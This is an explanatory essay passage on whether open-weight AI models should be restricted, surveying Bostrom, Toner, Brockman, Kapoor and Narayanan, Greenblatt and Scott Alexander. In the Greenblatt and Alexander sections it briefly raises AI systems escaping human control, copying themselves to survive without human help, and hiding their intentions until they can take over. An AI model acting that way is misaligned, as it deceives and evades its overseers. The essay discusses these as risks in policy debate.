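### The vulnerable-world argument

Bostrom (2019) also argues, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that surviving some technologies might require far more control than any society has now. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

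His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban the materials or the research, but the secret would get out, and some people would use it. The argument has three premises about the present world:

1. States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every illegal act in advance.
2. No global authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
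3. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If a technology ever lets one such person cause mass destruction, then devastation is extremely likely unless the first or second of these changes. Persuading would-be destroyers not to act would help little, because a single one may be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

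Changing the first condition would require mass surveillance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software flagging suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He also thinks governments might have to build such a system before the danger appears, since a discovery could spread within days and the system would take years to set up.

Bostrom himself acknowledges that this remedy could be as harmful as the danger it is meant to prevent. A government with such a system could make rebellion impossible, and if a world government fell under the control of a pernicious ideology, no rival would be left to show a better way. He mentions possible protections, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, but doesn't claim that they would work. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the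 world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom's argument supports restrictions on open weights less than it may seem to. A model that let any novice start a deadly pandemic would be close to a black ball, but he considers stopping the spread of information a stopgap at best, because others will rediscover it. For biology he also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines to everyone. This would guard against misuse of both open and closed models, without requiring people to wear surveillance cameras.

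### Restricting models above a capability line

Most proposals for restriction apply only to models above some level of dangerous ability. The tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose work this way, and Amodei's mandatory safety tests could too. The reasoning is that enough people would attempt a catastrophic attack if a model made it much easier, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. If so, withholding the weights of such models is the only sure precaution, and restricting only those models preserves open access to most others and most of the benefits of openness.

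Some people support a risk limit on model releases as a way to get more open models. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market research organisation, proposes protecting developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, developers would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute believes that some models are both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, though it accepts that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

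Someone who supports a limit on which models can be released should change their mind about a particular model if attackers can already download an equally capable one, or if a worst-case test shows that the model gives them little extra help.

### Using the adaptation period

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the premises of the case for restriction but rejects its conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can keep track of the few organisations that build them. But a model with a fixed ability gets cheaper to train every year, so controlling that ability becomes both more intrusive and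 less effective. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil.

She calls the adaptation period an "adaptation buffer" and recommends treating it as a deadline. Once the leading models have a dangerous ability, everyone knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments can use the time to help power and water companies secure their systems, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports short delays to open releases because they lengthen the period, and better forecasting because it lets this work start sooner. She thinks the period for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun in early 2025.

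In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that controlling which models people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that these controls also block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend complementing such controls with adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from an ability that has already spread.

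This approach works only if the defences can be built within the period. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI found for cyber tasks is long enough to install many patches but much too short to produce a new vaccine. Toner says her strategy could fail if the period were too short, or if a new technique suddenly made already public models much better at hacking. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came close to this. If such jumps became normal, the case for longer delays would be stronger than she allows.

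### OpenAI's warning of August 2026

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned companies in *The Defender's Window* that they had little time to prepare. He noted that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier in cyber skills. He said that the next one, due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He did not ask for a ban, and OpenAI says in its cybersecurity plan that such capabilities will almost certainly become available worldwide.

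Brockman advised using AI for defence immediately. He had asked one of OpenAI's public models to check his own simple website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless on their own, and it fixed them over the next hour. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because it can find and repair the many small faults that people never get round to fixing.

OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells the security tools that Brockman recommends, though he also tells readers to consider competitors' products. His admission that OpenAI had underestimated its own models' ability to attack real systems is more credible because it doesn't flatter the company. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* uses Kimi K3's weaker results to suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat. But those results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, the model Brockman had in mind, which did better in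 later tests.

The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* calls the warning a specific, dated prediction. The warning gives a date but no number, so it is hard to prove wrong. A clear rise in successful attacks after 28 August would support it, especially if the targets included organisations previously too small to interest skilled attackers. If attacks didn't increase, companies would have less reason to treat the matter as an emergency, though they would still need to fix known flaws.

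### Resilience instead of limits on release

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before harm occurs, burdens those who wouldn't cause it, and bypasses the normal legislative process. The June order against Anthropic was extraordinary on all three counts.

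Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and controlling them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan think that limits on release can gain a few months at most, and that a government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, then research. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

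Opponents of restrictions would instead strengthen the things that attackers target. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could take down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster patches and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and they became standard tools for defenders. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

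The examples are better for cybersecurity than for biology, since the human immune system can't be patched like software. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US government does badly. Restricting a few companies is easier. Their argument would be much weaker if the defensive work didn't get done, or if a dangerous ability appeared for which no defence could be ready in time. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, so in practice they are closer to Toner than their criticism of restriction suggests.

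### Accepting some deaths to lower a larger risk

Greenblatt thinks that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. In his view, the ordinary benefits alone probably wouldn't justify release. His main fear is that much more powerful AI systems will escape human control and take over, which he considers about 30% likely. Published weights let researchers outside the companies study how to prevent this, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

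This argument depends mostly on the size of the larger risk. Greenblatt expects perhaps 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion deaths, 16,000 times the 100,000 expected from a year of open releases. A year of open releases would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the larger risk by more than one part in 16,000. Nobody could measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction, and Greenblatt accepts that open weights might also help outsiders build more powerful systems sooner.

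He doesn't campaign for release, partly because the deaths are much more certain than the benefit. He also says that a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against release either.

Several developments would change his view. If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would add much less. He would also expect open release to do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Testing an open-weight model's ability to do AI research could therefore matter more to him than another test of its ability in biology.

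### Waiting for a first small disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects open weights to become unsustainable but opposes spending effort on a ban now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, he argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact afterward. He concludes that people who want restrictions should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning, such as a takeover by an AI system that hides its intentions until it can win.

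He thinks there will be warning signs before misuse becomes catastrophic. He expects criminals to cause some billions of dollars in damage, and governments to act long before the internet collapses. Biological attacks by people outside governments have mostly failed, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of them is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks an attack by post that killed two people instead of one would be enough to cause a ban. In the meantime, people keep a technology they can own outright, and its defenders get a chance to show that the danger is manageable.

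The best counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no attack between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of r a year, and the interval between the two stages lasts t years, the chance of no warning is e^(−rt). For a one-year interval, that chance is 61% if attacks average one every two years and 14% if they average two a year. Alexander thinks AI will make attacks more frequent and deadlier, and the higher frequency would make a warning more likely. He also thinks hacking alone will alarm people enough.

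A ban after the first attack might stop the release of stronger models, but it would also leave other attackers with the weights of the model that made the attack possible. Waiting for an attack before imposing a ban is therefore reasonable if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but much harder to defend if dangerous abilities arrive in large jumps.
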